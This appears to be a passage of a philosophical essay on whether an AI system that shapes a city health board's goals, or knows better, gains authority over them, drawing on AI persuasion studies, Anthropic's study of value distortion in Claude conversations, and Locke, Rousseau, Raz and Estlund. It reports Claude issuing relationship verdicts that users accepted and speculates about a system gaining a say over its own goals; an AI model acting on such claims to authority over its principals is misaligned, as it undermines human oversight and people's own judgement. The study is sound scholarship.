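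Beliefs about means still matter to who sets goals, because funding vaccination this year is itself a tactical goal. An AI system that changes what board members believe about vaccines can therefore change what the board aims at, and the experiments make this plausible. They provide far less evidence about strategic goals and ideals, such as whether a city should care more about early deaths than about everyday convenience. Hackenburg and colleagues cite some work that comes closer to these, including *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), by Landes, Francis and Everett, as evidence that AI can change a person's moral stance.

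### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers followed up with their participants. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and by then neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

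Earlier studies of AI persuasion had followed people for only one or two months. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but people were equally likely to return whether they had talked to an AI or a human, at least in the policy experiments.

A lasting new aim would presumably still be detectable half a year later, so the fading is evidence against a single conversation lastingly changing what most people want. It doesn't rule out large changes in a few people. An average of 1.9 points could mean that everyone moved by about 2, or that one person in ten moved by 19 and the rest went back to where they had started. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect, which matters for a board that consults the same system every month.

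A brief change of mind may be enough to have a lasting effect on what an institution does. The health board votes once, so if the case for vaccination moves its members by 13 points on the evening of the meeting, the city will be running a vaccination programme long after most of them have returned to their old opinions. To undo it, the board would have to reopen the question after it had already hired nurses and signed contracts.

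### Value judgements in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, software rather than people read the conversations. A small Claude model screened out those with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical tasks, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.

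The scales separate beliefs from values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species, which would distort her beliefs. It might not mislead her about the facts but pressure her into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection, when that isn't what she values. Or she might keep her own beliefs and values, but the public comment she asks the assistant to write might fail to express them.

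A transcript rarely reveals what a person's values are, so the researchers could not observe most such distortions and instead rated the potential for them. Anthropic also explains in its summary that snapshots of conversations cannot directly confirm harm. By this standard, a visit to the doctor has potential for distortion too, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about her illness. Whether harm follows depends on how the doctor behaves.

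Severe potential for distorted value judgements was rare. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's figure as about 1 in 2,100 conversations, which would be about 700 in the sample. The figure was 1 in 1,300 for beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of any kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In a typical severe case, a user repeatedly asked whether her partner was manipulative or whether she was in the wrong. Claude answered with verdicts such as "toxic" and "you deserve better", and she accepted them.

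People's values also develop in good ways through conversation, and the classifier's instructions include the line "Not all value influence is distortion." Asking questions, offering several perspectives and suggesting ways to think through a problem all get a rating of "none". In one example, a user spends ten messages on what a good person does when a friend is in an abusive relationship. The assistant keeps asking what worries her and what matters most, and she reaches her own conclusion. The rating is "severe" for a user who asks "Do you think I'm a good person?" more than forty times, and for one who hands the assistant moral questions from every part of her life and says she trusts its judgement above her own. Disagreeing with the assistant usually lowers the rating, because it suggests that the user is still working out her own view.

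Another rule distinguishes reasons that apply a user's values from reasons that add new ones. An assistant that recommends a job because the user said she values stability is applying her value, but if it recommends the job because the job pays more, it has added a value she may never have endorsed. Molinaro and colleagues made a similar distinction between inferred and endorsed goals.

These rules are sensible, but they rate how a conversation went, and people can arrive at values of their own in conversations that rate badly. A woman might ask outright whether she was wrong to stop visiting her father, hear "yes", and recognise at once that she had always thought so. Conversely, an assistant that used gentle questions to lead her to its preferred answer might get a rating of none. The report to the health board would probably also rate low, since no member asked for a moral verdict or expressed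 special trust in the system, even though its ranking proposed a new strategic goal for the city.

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. In some of the latter, people sent a former partner or a relative messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". They found no case of a distorted value judgement. That is weak evidence that none occurred, since they could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values have changed will judge the change by her new values and may see nothing to regret.

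Users don't seem to dislike this kind of help. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that trained an assistant mainly to earn such ratings might therefore end up with one that gives verdicts. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers overall.

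### How far to trust the ratings

To check the classifier, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because there are only four levels, and rating a moderate case as severe still counts as within one.

Because severe cases are rare, even a low error rate matters. If Opus 4.5 read 110,233 conversations and rated about 700 as severe for value judgements, then wrongly giving that rating to 1 in every 300 conversations would account for about 370 of the 700, or roughly half. A check on 50 conversations can't detect an error rate that low. The classifier could also miss real cases, and in a separate test the screening model wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential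 for distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

Because Claude is used to judge Claude, the classifier may also miss moral assumptions in the assistant's answers that both models share. Comparing the ratings with those of one human labeller helps only where that person would notice the assumption. Readers from different political and religious backgrounds could look for such assumptions, but privacy rules make it difficult to show them real conversations.

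The study also didn't record what users valued beforehand or what similar people decided without an assistant, so Sharma and colleagues cannot tell how much Claude changed the marriages, careers and quarrels that users discussed. Their data do come from real conversations, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues showed that their AI systems caused a change of 13 points in an artificial setting.

### Users who treat the assistant as an authority

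Another scale in *Who's in Charge?* measures "authority projection", which means placing the AI above oneself. In a mild case, a user calls Claude the expert on nutrition and promises to follow its advice. In severe cases, users called it "Master", "guru" or "goddess", asked permission to sleep and offered to submit to its wisdom. Severe cases were rare, and some came from role-play. The researchers also examined the role users gave Claude in 539 conversations, and the most common role was expert, mentor or adviser.

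The instructions distinguish authority projection from asking for help. A user who asks what to do twenty times but never says that Claude's judgement is better than hers may depend on Claude without projecting authority onto it. The distinction is useful because the two patterns are evidence of different parts of de facto authority. Habitually asking Claude for decisions is evidence of obedience, while some of the statements that count as projection are evidence of a belief that Claude has the right to decide.

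The scale places trust in knowledge and submission to commands on a single continuum, but they involve different kinds of authority. "You know more than me" credits Claude with theoretical authority, which concerns what to believe. "Your decisions are ORDERS", another phrase from the summaries, treats it as a practical authority, which concerns what to do. A person can consistently believe that an assistant knows far more than she does about nutrition and that it has no authority over what she eats.

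Distortion was more common in conversations with more authority projection. The researchers treat this as a correlation, and part of it arises because the definitions overlap. If a user says she trusts Claude's judgement more than her own, her statement counts both as evidence for a severe rating on value judgements and as authority projection. The finding would be more informative if researchers had asked people beforehand how much authority they gave the assistant and then looked for distortion in their conversations.

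For *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) surveyed 610 people. "Algority" is their word for a person's tendency to treat algorithms as authorities where they might otherwise defer to human experts. The questionnaire covered trust in automation, beliefs about how often automated systems make mistakes, and attitudes to authority in general, such as whether a soldier should obey an order he disagrees with. It also asked whether respondents would prefer a human or an AI to judge a criminal case, conduct a job interview or decide on a loan.

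Trust in automation was the main factor associated with deferring to AI. Attitudes to authority also made a difference in ethically sensitive cases. The link with trust isn't surprising, because agreeing that one can rely on automated systems is close to agreeing to defer to AI in the scenarios. The respondents were computer science students in Milan and people recruited through them, so they may be unusually comfortable with software. They answered between November 2022 and January 2024, well before the models that beat the debaters existed. The survey recorded only what they said they would do.

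Milella and Cabitza define epistemic authority as being considered convincing about "what is true and, consequently, what it is better to do". But what is better to do also depends on how one weighs competing goals, which this definition leaves out. A respondent who prefers an AI judge may think it will find the facts more reliably, or she may be content to let it decide how severely a court should punish theft. The second attitude gives AI a say over aims, but asking which judge she prefers doesn't show which attitude she holds.

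Better surveys could separate these attitudes, and better experiments could measure how often people act on them. Together they could show that a system has de facto authority over a group. But if every member of the health board came to think the AI system was entitled to set the city's goals, a researcher could record that agreement and still not know whether the board had any power to let the system set them.

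Calling someone by a title like "Master" does little to settle whether they have authority. In some transcripts that the classifier flagged for authority projection, the roles were reversed, and users made Claude call them "Master". These users were probably entitled to tell Claude what to do, within limits, but only because it was working for them.

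## Whether having formed someone's goals gives a right to direct them

The health board would not be aiming at vaccination if the AI system had never ranked the city's problems. The goal is in that sense the system's work, and people usually have some say over their own work. The argument from origin applies this thought to any influencer, X:

1. These goals exist because of X.
2. What X brings about is X's to direct.
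3. So X may direct these goals.

Directing a goal here means having the final say over what it requires and when to give it up. If the argument succeeded, the board would need the system's permission to move the money to screening in January, even if every member wanted to move it.

A board's goal doesn't exist apart from the board, so whoever directs the goal also directs the members. The premise that someone who brings a thing about has the right to direct it sounds reasonable for a potter and a bowl, but defending it requires cases in which someone shapes other people's goals and thereby gains the right to direct those people.

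### Parents, teachers and founders

Parents, teachers and founders seem to be cases where forming someone's goals gives a right to direct them. A mother teaches her daughter to care about honesty and swimming, and also sets her bedtime. A chemistry teacher who makes his pupils want to become scientists also sets their homework. A charity's founder writes its mission and then, as its chair, tells the staff how to pursue it. These people shape goals more deeply than any newspaper does, and hardly anyone doubts that they have some authority.

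We can test whether shaping someone's goals gives a person authority to direct them by looking at people who have only the influence or only the authority. A man who adopts a nine-year-old has a father's authority from the day the adoption takes effect, before he has shaped any of her goals. A substitute teacher can set work on her first morning, and a charity's new chair can direct staff towards a mission that someone else wrote. But a grandmother may have given a girl her love of music and still have no right to enrol her in a conservatory, and a founder who has left a charity's board can't give the charity's staff orders.

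Parental authority also shrinks as a parent's influence on a child's goals accumulates. A mother has had far more influence on her daughter's goals by the time the girl is eighteen than she had when the girl was three. If that influence gave her authority, her authority would be greatest when her daughter turned eighteen, but most of it ends around then.

The founder is still a good source on what the charity's mission meant. If the mission is to "relieve hunger in the county" and the trustees wonder whether that includes school meals, she can tell them what she had in mind. But the trustees still decide what the charity will do.

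### Filmer and Locke on fatherhood

In a seventeenth-century dispute about kings, the English royalist Filmer made a bolder version of the argument. His *Patriarcha*, written around 1640 and published in 1680, traced all political authority to fatherhood. In Filmer's account, Adam ruled his children because he was their father, the patriarchs after him ruled theirs, and kings inherited the right. Filmer held that a father governs "by no other law than by his own will", although the law of nature obliges him to do his best to preserve his family.

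Filmer was writing about who brings people into existence, not who forms their goals. But a father helps create the whole person, including their capacity to have goals. If fatherhood gives no lasting right to rule, suggesting a vaccination programme is unlikely to give one.

Filmer's theory has its own weakness, because the ruler's right it defends does not depend on his having fathered anyone. Kings did not father their subjects, so Filmer said that they are, or should be regarded as, heirs of the first fathers. On this view, a child who inherits a throne has a father's right over old men. Filmer held that even a usurper exercises a father's authority.

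John Locke replied in *Of Adam's Title to Sovereignty by Fatherhood*, a chapter of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1690). He found no argument in Filmer for why begetting children gives a father the right to rule them, so he addressed one he had heard from others, that fathers have power over their children's lives because they gave them life. Locke answered that someone who gives a thing doesn't always have a right to take it back. He also held that God, rather than the father, makes the child in the relevant sense, because fathers don't know how a living body works and seldom intend to conceive a child.

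The points about ignorance and intention don't apply to someone who shapes goals on purpose. A cello teacher may know exactly how she gave a boy his ambition to play professionally, and may have worked at it for years. Locke's point about gifts still applies to her, since she can't forbid him to give up the cello at thirty.

Robert Nozick thought that if parents don't own their children because they don't understand how a child is made, Locke's theory of property fails too. Locke believed that people own what they produce, including trees they plant, though no planter understands how a tree grows. If ignorance doesn't stop the planter from owning the tree, it shouldn't stop parents from owning the child. Franklin-Hall (2012), in *Creation and Authority*, replies that Locke distinguished creation from production. A creator fixes what a thing is and what it is for, which Locke thought only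 God could do. Producers have only the rights that moral law gives them. For Locke, property is a way for equals to share the world's resources, so it can't include owning one of those equals, even one the owner had made.

Franklin-Hall warns that this reading depends on Locke's theology, and that without that theology we need another explanation of why infants count as equals and why their own parents should raise them. The health board's case is easier because its members are adults who already reason for themselves.

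In *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of the second treatise, Locke argues that parents' power comes from their duty to look after children who can't yet reason for themselves. This power is temporary, like swaddling clothes that loosen as the child grows and finally drop off. When the son reaches the maturity that made his father free, he is free too. In a passage that Franklin-Hall quotes, Locke adds that a father who stops caring for his child loses his power over the child, and that a foster-father who takes in an abandoned child has as much power as a natural father.

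Locke says parents have a duty to "inform the mind" of the child, which includes shaping her goals. On his account, parents may shape a child's goals because they are already responsible for her, whereas the argument from origin needs the responsibility to come from the shaping. This fits the adoptive father, who has the duty before he has had any influence, and it explains why parents' authority shrinks as their influence accumulates.

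Locke's best example is a king who dies as soon as his heir is born. The infant is now sovereign. His mother, nurse and tutors will govern him for years and form most of his opinions, but this gives them none of his royal authority. An AI system that had taught a new board member everything she believed about public health would be in the tutors' position, except that she is an adult and doesn't need a guardian.

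Having created someone or formed their goals may still matter in a smaller way. Franklin-Hall notes that begetting a child might help determine who should hold the office of parent, even if it doesn't determine the powers of that office. Philosophers have argued that parents owe their children care because they brought them into existence in a helpless state. Similarly, a company whose system persuaded the board to fund vaccination may owe the board a prompt warning if the figures turn out to be wrong, but that duty wouldn't give the company a right to decide for the board.

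### Advertisers, lobbyists and recruiters

Outside families and schools, people constantly form each other's goals, and no one thinks this gives them authority over those goals. A shoe company's advertisements may give a woman the idea of running a marathon, which she would never have had otherwise. The company still has no right to order her to train on Sundays or to object when she takes up swimming instead. A lobbyist may give a senator both the aim of cheaper housing and the text of a bill, but the legislature can rewrite the bill without asking the lobbyist.

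Recruiters to extremist groups may form goals more thoroughly than either. A recruiter can give a lonely nineteen-year-old a cause, a set of friends and a plan, until he has few goals from before they met. The young man would still do nothing wrong by leaving, and his family would be right to help him, even though the argument from origin would give the recruiter an unusually strong claim to direct him.

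A defender could restrict the argument to honest and well-meant influence. That would exclude the recruiter, but not a friend who sincerely talks someone into learning Welsh, and the friend has no right to decide whether she keeps it up. If the defender also requires the influencer to be responsible for the other person's welfare, then the authority comes from that responsibility rather than from the influence, as Locke thought.

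### From force to influence

Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), attacks another attempt to turn a fact about power into a right. In book I, chapter 3, he supposes for the sake of argument that the strongest have a right to rule because they are strongest. Anyone who became stronger would then take over the right, and anyone who could disobey safely would be entitled to disobey. While the force lasts, people obey because they must, and when it fails the right disappears with it. Rousseau concludes that the word "right" adds nothing to "force" here. A traveller who could keep his purse from a robber with a pistol has no duty to hand it over.

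Rousseau's argument applies only partly to influence. He says that giving way to force is an act of necessity, not of will, whereas the board's members voted willingly. But his point about rights that come and go still applies. Suppose the AI system had the right to set the board's goal for as long as the members found it convincing. A member who was convinced would vote for vaccination anyway, and one who changed her mind would no longer have a duty to go along. If a more persuasive system arrived before the next meeting, the right would pass to that system. The right would lapse as soon as the members disagreed with the decision, which is when a right to decide matters most.

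Someone who argues from origin can answer this objection, though the strong man cannot. His strength can fail, but if the system formed the board's goal in May, it will always be true that it did. A right based on having formed the goal would therefore not lapse when a member changed her mind.

Aristotle said that some people are born for slavery. In his chapter on the first societies, Rousseau replied that Aristotle "took the effect for the cause", because slaves can lose even the desire to escape. A master who has destroyed that desire has formed his slaves' goals about as completely as anyone can. If forming someone's goals gave a right to direct them, he would gain a right that he lacked when he held them only by force, and treating them worse would strengthen his claim.

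Rousseau also denied that one generation can permanently bind the next. He held that a father may set conditions for his children's welfare while they are young but can't give away their freedom for good, and that an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if each new generation could accept or reject it. Similarly, if a charity founder's wishes still bind the trustees after fifty years, it is because a legal deed requires the trustees to follow them. A court could enforce the same deed even if the founder's lawyer had thought up the mission.

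### Rival influencers

Several influences usually shape a goal, which causes a different problem. Suppose one member of the nine-member health board already favoured vaccination, the AI system's report persuaded two more, and articles in the local newspaper persuaded another two. The proposal passed by five votes to four. If either the report or the articles had been missing, it would have had only three votes and failed.

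So the goal exists because of the system and just as much because of the newspaper. If bringing something about gives a right to direct it, both the system and the newspaper may direct the programme. When the system recommends clinics in schools and the newspaper campaigns for clinics in supermarkets, the board would have to obey both, which it can't do.

In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that begetting a child does not give dominion over it. Every child has two parents, so if it did, the child would be equally subject to both, and "no man can obey two masters". He based parental dominion on the child's consent instead, and gave it to whoever keeps the child alive. Locke extended this argument from conflicting authority to grandfathers. On Filmer's theory, a grandfather has absolute power over both his son and his son's children, so he could excuse a grandson from honouring his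 father, which Locke thought obviously false.

Hobbes overstates the point, because people can share authority. Two parents or nine board members can do so because they have some way to settle disagreements, such as a court or a majority vote. Influence doesn't provide one. A rule that the most influential party decides wouldn't help this board, since the system and the newspaper influenced it equally. Anyone who proposed that rule would also have to explain what gives it authority.

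The board and the AI system also shape each other's goals. The board tells the system to concentrate on preventable deaths and corrects its reports, while the system's rankings influence the board's goals. If shaping gave authority, each could direct the other, and each would have the final say over the purpose of the city's health programme. If the system chose to prevent deaths and the board chose to shorten waiting times, each would have to give way to the other. Two people can sensibly have authority over each other only when it covers different matters. A surgeon may give a nurse orders in the operating theatre and take orders from him in the volunteer fire brigade that he commands.

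### What gives a developer authority over its system

The company that trains an AI system forms its goals, often more deliberately than parents form a child's. Most people also think the company may decide, within limits, what its system aims at. If forming an agent's goals does not give a right to direct them, the company's authority needs another basis.

If helping to train a system were enough to give someone the right to direct it, too many people would have that right. The engineers who chose the methods shaped the system, as did the workers who rated its answers and the huge number of writers whose text it learned from. But a novelist whose books were in the training data has no right to give it orders. A thief who copies the system and retrains it to favour one manufacturer's vaccines gives the copy a new goal, but gains no right to direct it. A company that lawfully buys the developer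 does gain the right to direct the system, even though it had no part in the training.

Ownership and law explain these cases better. An owner can decide how to use a thing and keep others from using it, within legal limits. A haulage firm, for example, can choose its lorries' routes but must obey the motorway speed limit. But a supplier may own the system that the health board rents, while the contract gives the board the right to set the system's goals.

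Responsibility for harm supports a narrower authority. A company that has to answer for what its system does needs to be able to correct it, restrict it and switch it off. Like parental power in Locke's account, this authority comes from a duty and extends only as far as the duty requires. It would entitle the company to stop the system from inventing cancer figures, but not to decide whether a city should prefer screening to vaccination. Having trained the system supports the company's authority only because it is one reason to hold the company responsible.

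In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a purely theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, Ferreira (2026) separates where an agent's goals came from and who has authority over its pursuit of them. An agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation that sets out what the agent may do on that person's behalf and that the person can revoke. Without a mandate, an agent is autonomous, even if all its goals came from outside. "Ownership and goal origin do not decide the form", Ferreira writes. Two copies of the same system, with the same training and goals, could therefore be classified differently, one as delegated and the other as autonomous.

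Ferreira also distinguishes an agent's owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down, from its principal, whose mandate determines what it is entitled to do. If the health board revoked its mandate, the system could keep running but would lose its authority to act for the board. The supplier could shut the system down whatever the board wanted. The agent answers to the principal while a mandate is in force, and responsibility falls on the owner when there is none. Ferreira wants every agent, including an autonomous one, to have an identifiable owner who can actually shut it down. Influence alone gives no authority under this scheme, so an order on a web page that the system reads is at most evidence for it to consider.

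This classification is helpful, but it can't by itself show who is entitled to grant a mandate. The thief could write one for the stolen copy, with limits and a power to revoke it. That mandate would be worthless because the thief has neither the contract with the supplier nor the legal powers that make the board's mandate valid.

### If the system had interests of its own

Ownership is a good basis for authority over a thing that has no interests, meaning that nothing can go well or badly for it. It would be a much less adequate basis for authority over an AI system that had interests, though whether any system does is unsettled. In Locke's scheme, as Franklin-Hall explains it, owners may use property for their own benefit, but whoever governs a person must do so for that person's good. Animals fall somewhere in between, since a farmer owns her cows and decides where they graze but may not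 torment them. Interests alone would therefore limit what a developer could do to an AI system without ending the developer's right to direct it.

A system's capacity to understand and follow moral rules would change its developer's authority more. Locke based human freedom on that capacity, and he didn't restrict it to creatures of human shape. Franklin-Hall cites Locke's remark that a monkey able to reason with general ideas would be subject to law and, in that sense, a man. A developer whose system had this capacity would have authority more like a parent's, which exists for a purpose and ends.

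Locke granted that anyone who could design a living creature and put a soul into it "might indeed have some pretence to destroy his own workmanship". In a footnote, Franklin-Hall asks whether people who designed a rational being through artificial intelligence would then have a creator's rights. Locke could have answered that whatever humans make still belongs to God, but then he wouldn't have needed much of his argument against Filmer. If a father claimed to have made his child, Locke challenged him to mend it when it was out of order, or at least to say where the defect lay. AI developers don't yet meet that standard, since they often can't say which part of a neural network produces a given behaviour.

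Whether people who formed an agent's goals have a right to direct those goals should not depend on how well they understand the agent. If a couple chose every one of their daughter's genes and planned every lesson she had, she would still owe them no obedience at forty.

A developer might reply that its system, unlike the daughter, wants to obey. But if training produced that wish, the wish can't show that the developer had a right to train it in, for the same reason that the contentment of Rousseau's slaves doesn't justify their master. Responsibility for harm would still justify keeping control of the system while nobody could tell whether its judgement was sound, but it would be hard to know when that control should end. Locke could point to the age of twenty-one in English law and to long experience of children growing up, but we have no comparable experience with AI systems. A developer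 that profited from the system's work would also have a reason to keep judging it immature.

If a system did come of age, it would gain a say over its own goals. But it would have no right to set the health board's goals, just as a grown daughter has no right to run her parents' lives.

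## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

A defender of the AI system could drop the claim that it formed the board's goals and argue instead that it chooses better than the board. Suppose that for ten years the system has chosen between pairs of health programmes for many cities, and that each city's board wrote down its own choice before seeing the system's. Five years later, the board members compared how both programmes had turned out in different places and said which they should have picked. The system's choices matched the members' later judgement in 80 cases out of 100, and the boards' original choices matched it in 60.

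A board that keeps trusting its own judgment after seeing these figures will let people die whom it could have saved, and residents might ask what they gain from having humans make the worse choice. In an emergency, most people would do what the better judge told them. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, imagines a heart attack on an aeroplane. A doctor on board can't carry out the resuscitation himself, so he instructs another passenger. That passenger ought to obey because the doctor orders it, even though nobody elected or hired him. If knowing better is enough to give the doctor authority on the plane, it isn't obvious why it would not be enough in the city.

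### Raz's service conception

Raz's theory of authority offers an account of how knowing better could give a right to decide. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". Wolff had answered that nothing could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought every rational person has an inviolable duty to act on her own moral assessment, and breaches it whenever she obeys a command regardless of its merits. Raz replies that people who rely on their own assessment sometimes do worse at acting on the reasons they are trying to follow. On his "service conception", an authority's job is to help people do what they already have reason to do.

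Raz's theory centres on the normal justification thesis, which McBride (2011) quotes in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. It holds that a person normally has authority over you if you are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to you by accepting her directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, give the example of a speed limit. A driver who keeps to it will probably do better in the long run than one who works out the fastest safe speed for every stretch of road.

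Raz also argues, in his dependence thesis, that authorities should base their directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people they direct. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, describes a yacht club whose directors ban inflatable water toys from the marina. The directors may give some weight to administrative convenience, but they should act mostly for reasons the members share, such as their interest in a well-run club. An AI system that favoured vaccination because its supplier owned a vaccine company would fail this test, even if vaccination were the best choice.

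According to Raz's pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive replaces the reasons the authority was supposed to consider. People should not weigh the directive alongside those reasons, because that would count them twice. Raz compares the directive to a court's judgment, after which the parties can't argue the same case again.

The figures from the ten-year trial show why this might be a good policy. If the system's errors are independent of the boards', both are right in 48 cases out of 100 and both are wrong in 8. They disagree in the other 44, and the system is right in 32 of those. A board that always follows the system gets 80 right. A board that treats the system's choice as one more consideration, and overrules it in half of their disagreements with no skill at picking which half, gets 70. A board that could recognise the 12 cases in which it was right and the system wrong would get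 92, but it would need to know something about the system's weaknesses that isn't in the trial figures.

Raz also has an independence condition, which limits the normal justification thesis to matters where choosing well is more important than choosing for oneself. An adviser who could predict happy marriages would not acquire the right to pick people's spouses. The condition protects the board less than it protects people choosing a spouse, because the board's members are spending public money on other people's health and have no personal claim to make their own mistakes with it. The city's residents may have a better claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes political theorist Anna Stilz's view that people have an interest in living under institutions that in some way reflect their own judgements and priorities. If she is right, a city could lose something by letting a system set its priorities,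 even if the system chose better ones.

Authority of this sort is piecemeal. The system might have it over a board that chooses correctly 60 times in 100 but not over a neighbouring board that does so 85 times, and it might have none over housing. Raz also says that his two conditions are not always sufficient and that other moral considerations may matter. Still, the system appears to satisfy the normal justification thesis for the first board and this kind of choice, and superior knowledge is unlikely to provide a better case for its authority.

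### The step from expert to boss

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, concedes that democracy looks foolish beside medicine, where nobody would settle a life-and-death question by holding a vote. He nevertheless rejects "epistocracy", his name for rule by those who know best. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out the argument for it roughly as follows:

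1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small group of people know them.
3. If so, those people should rule.
4. So those people should rule.

Estlund accepts that political questions have true answers, which many democrats deny, but only in a sense he calls very minimal. If it is unjust to leave the poorest district without a clinic, then it is true that it is unjust. He also grants that some people know the answers better than others, since everyone thinks some people's political judgement is much worse than other people's. He rejects the third premise, which moves from expertise to authority. He calls this move the expert/boss fallacy and replies to anyone who makes it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He points out that even a doctor's right to treat patients comes mainly from their consent. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would help still may not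 perform it on a competent adult who refuses.

Estlund also made the argument in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound. Caplan had argued that voters hold systematically mistaken beliefs about economics. His case for giving economists more votes needs some principle that connects knowing with ruling. Estlund considers the principle that whoever actually knows best may make the laws and enforce them. We would then only need to decide whether Catholic doctrine was correct to know whether Catholics had the right to rule everyone else. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would need to decide that. Estlund thinks the principle is no better when applied to economists.

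An argument that states the third premise openly is valid, so "fallacy" is too strong a word for it. Estlund's question shows that the premise needs a defence, and Raz offers one. But the Catholic example is a problem for Raz's defence too. If Catholic doctrine were true, an atheist might well comply better with the reasons that apply to him by obeying a bishop. Raz could answer that people should decide their religion for themselves, or that the atheist cannot know that the bishop is right. The second answer makes authority depend on what its subjects can recognise, which is also Estlund's conclusion.

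### Whose doubts count

Estlund holds that a claim to expertise can justify political authority only if it is acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy and vicious views do not qualify, so the objections of someone who wants to subordinate other races carry no weight. But a view can qualify without being true. An atheist's refusal to accept government by Catholic doctrine, for example, counts even if the pope does know God's will.

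Estlund conjectures that no comparison between people who supposedly know better and everyone else would pass this test. Educated people might share some trait that distorts their moral judgement. Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund replied that a reasonable citizen could still suspect an undiscovered trait. The suspicion counts even if it is wrong. Similarly, a resident could accept the AI system's record and still suspect that it neglects problems that rarely reach a hospital, such as loneliness or damp housing.

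Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". If "reasonable" just means popular, he argued, then Estlund has assumed democracy in order to defend it. If it doesn't, then objections based on many of the public's economic views should not count either, because those views are at least "moderately crazy and vicious". He asked how wrong a majority could be before Estlund would disqualify it.

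The charge of circularity fails because Estlund doesn't define reasonable views by how many people hold them. A tiny religious sect's views might qualify even though those of a majority that wanted racial domination would not. Caplan's question about the boundary is better. Estlund leaves it largely open, saying only that there will be some list of disqualifying features, and much depends on that list. If nobody could reasonably reject the results of a well-run ten-year trial, then every reasonable resident might accept the system's claim to predict deaths more accurately than the board. It would be much harder to get them all to accept its claim to know how many deaths a shorter wait is worth.

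Estlund thinks knowledge has some bearing on authority. If only fairness mattered, a city could choose between screening and vaccination by tossing a coin, since residents would be equal in having no influence over the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a convict he privately believes innocent, because a proper trial binds him even when its verdict is mistaken. But it would not bind him if trials had no tendency to reach the truth. Democratic decisions likewise bind, within limits, because they come from a procedure that does better than chance and can be accepted as doing so from every qualified point of view. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues against Raz that the soundness of democracy's results can't completely explain its authority.

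Lippert-Rasmussen thinks Estlund's argument fails to block every form of epistocracy, but he rejects the third premise for a different reason, which is that the options available may depend on who decides. Suppose the AI system, deciding alone, had three options that would prevent 30, 25 and 20 deaths, and it chose the first. If the board decided after public hearings, more parents might trust the programmes and more volunteers might help, so that the same options would prevent 45, 38 and 28. A board that picked the second-best option would still prevent 38 deaths, 8 more than the system. Lippert-Rasmussen calls this argument modest. It shows that greater expertise does not always justify greater authority, but it would favour the system in a city whose residents trusted the system more than the board.

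### Good reasons to follow and standing to demand

Stephen Darwall, another critic of Raz, argues that a person can have excellent reasons to follow someone who has no authority over him. McBride quotes his example of a man who would provide better for his retirement if he simply followed a financial expert's directives, and who would lose nothing important by doing so. The normal justification thesis seems to apply, yet the expert has no right to his obedience. If he ignores her and retires poor, he has been foolish but has not wronged her.

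*Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (Darwall 2011) calls the benefits of obedience "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Someone with authority has the standing to make demands of people and hold them to account for ignoring those demands, and Darwall thinks no amount of useful guidance can create that standing. Star and Delmas discuss his example of an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner may do well to treat the order as binding even though the clock has no standing to give it.

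Raz agreed that the financial expert had no practical authority, but denied that his theory gave her any. Once she has named a pension fund and her client believes her, he knows as well as she does which fund to choose, so the thesis no longer applies. She has epistemic authority, also called theoretical authority. Raz contrasted this with problems of coordination. Before there is a traffic law, no expert can discover which side of the road people ought to use, and the law itself gives drivers a reason to keep left.

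The AI system's recommendation is like the pension advice. Once the members have good reason to trust the system and know that it recommends vaccination, they can believe that vaccination is best and vote for it. So on Raz's own reading, the leading theory that bases authority on its benefits to those who obey does not give an accurate adviser a right to decide. The system might acquire some practical authority over matters where the city mainly needs a single answer, such as which week every school should hold its clinic. But any clear rule that people followed would meet that need, so this authority would owe little to superior knowledge.

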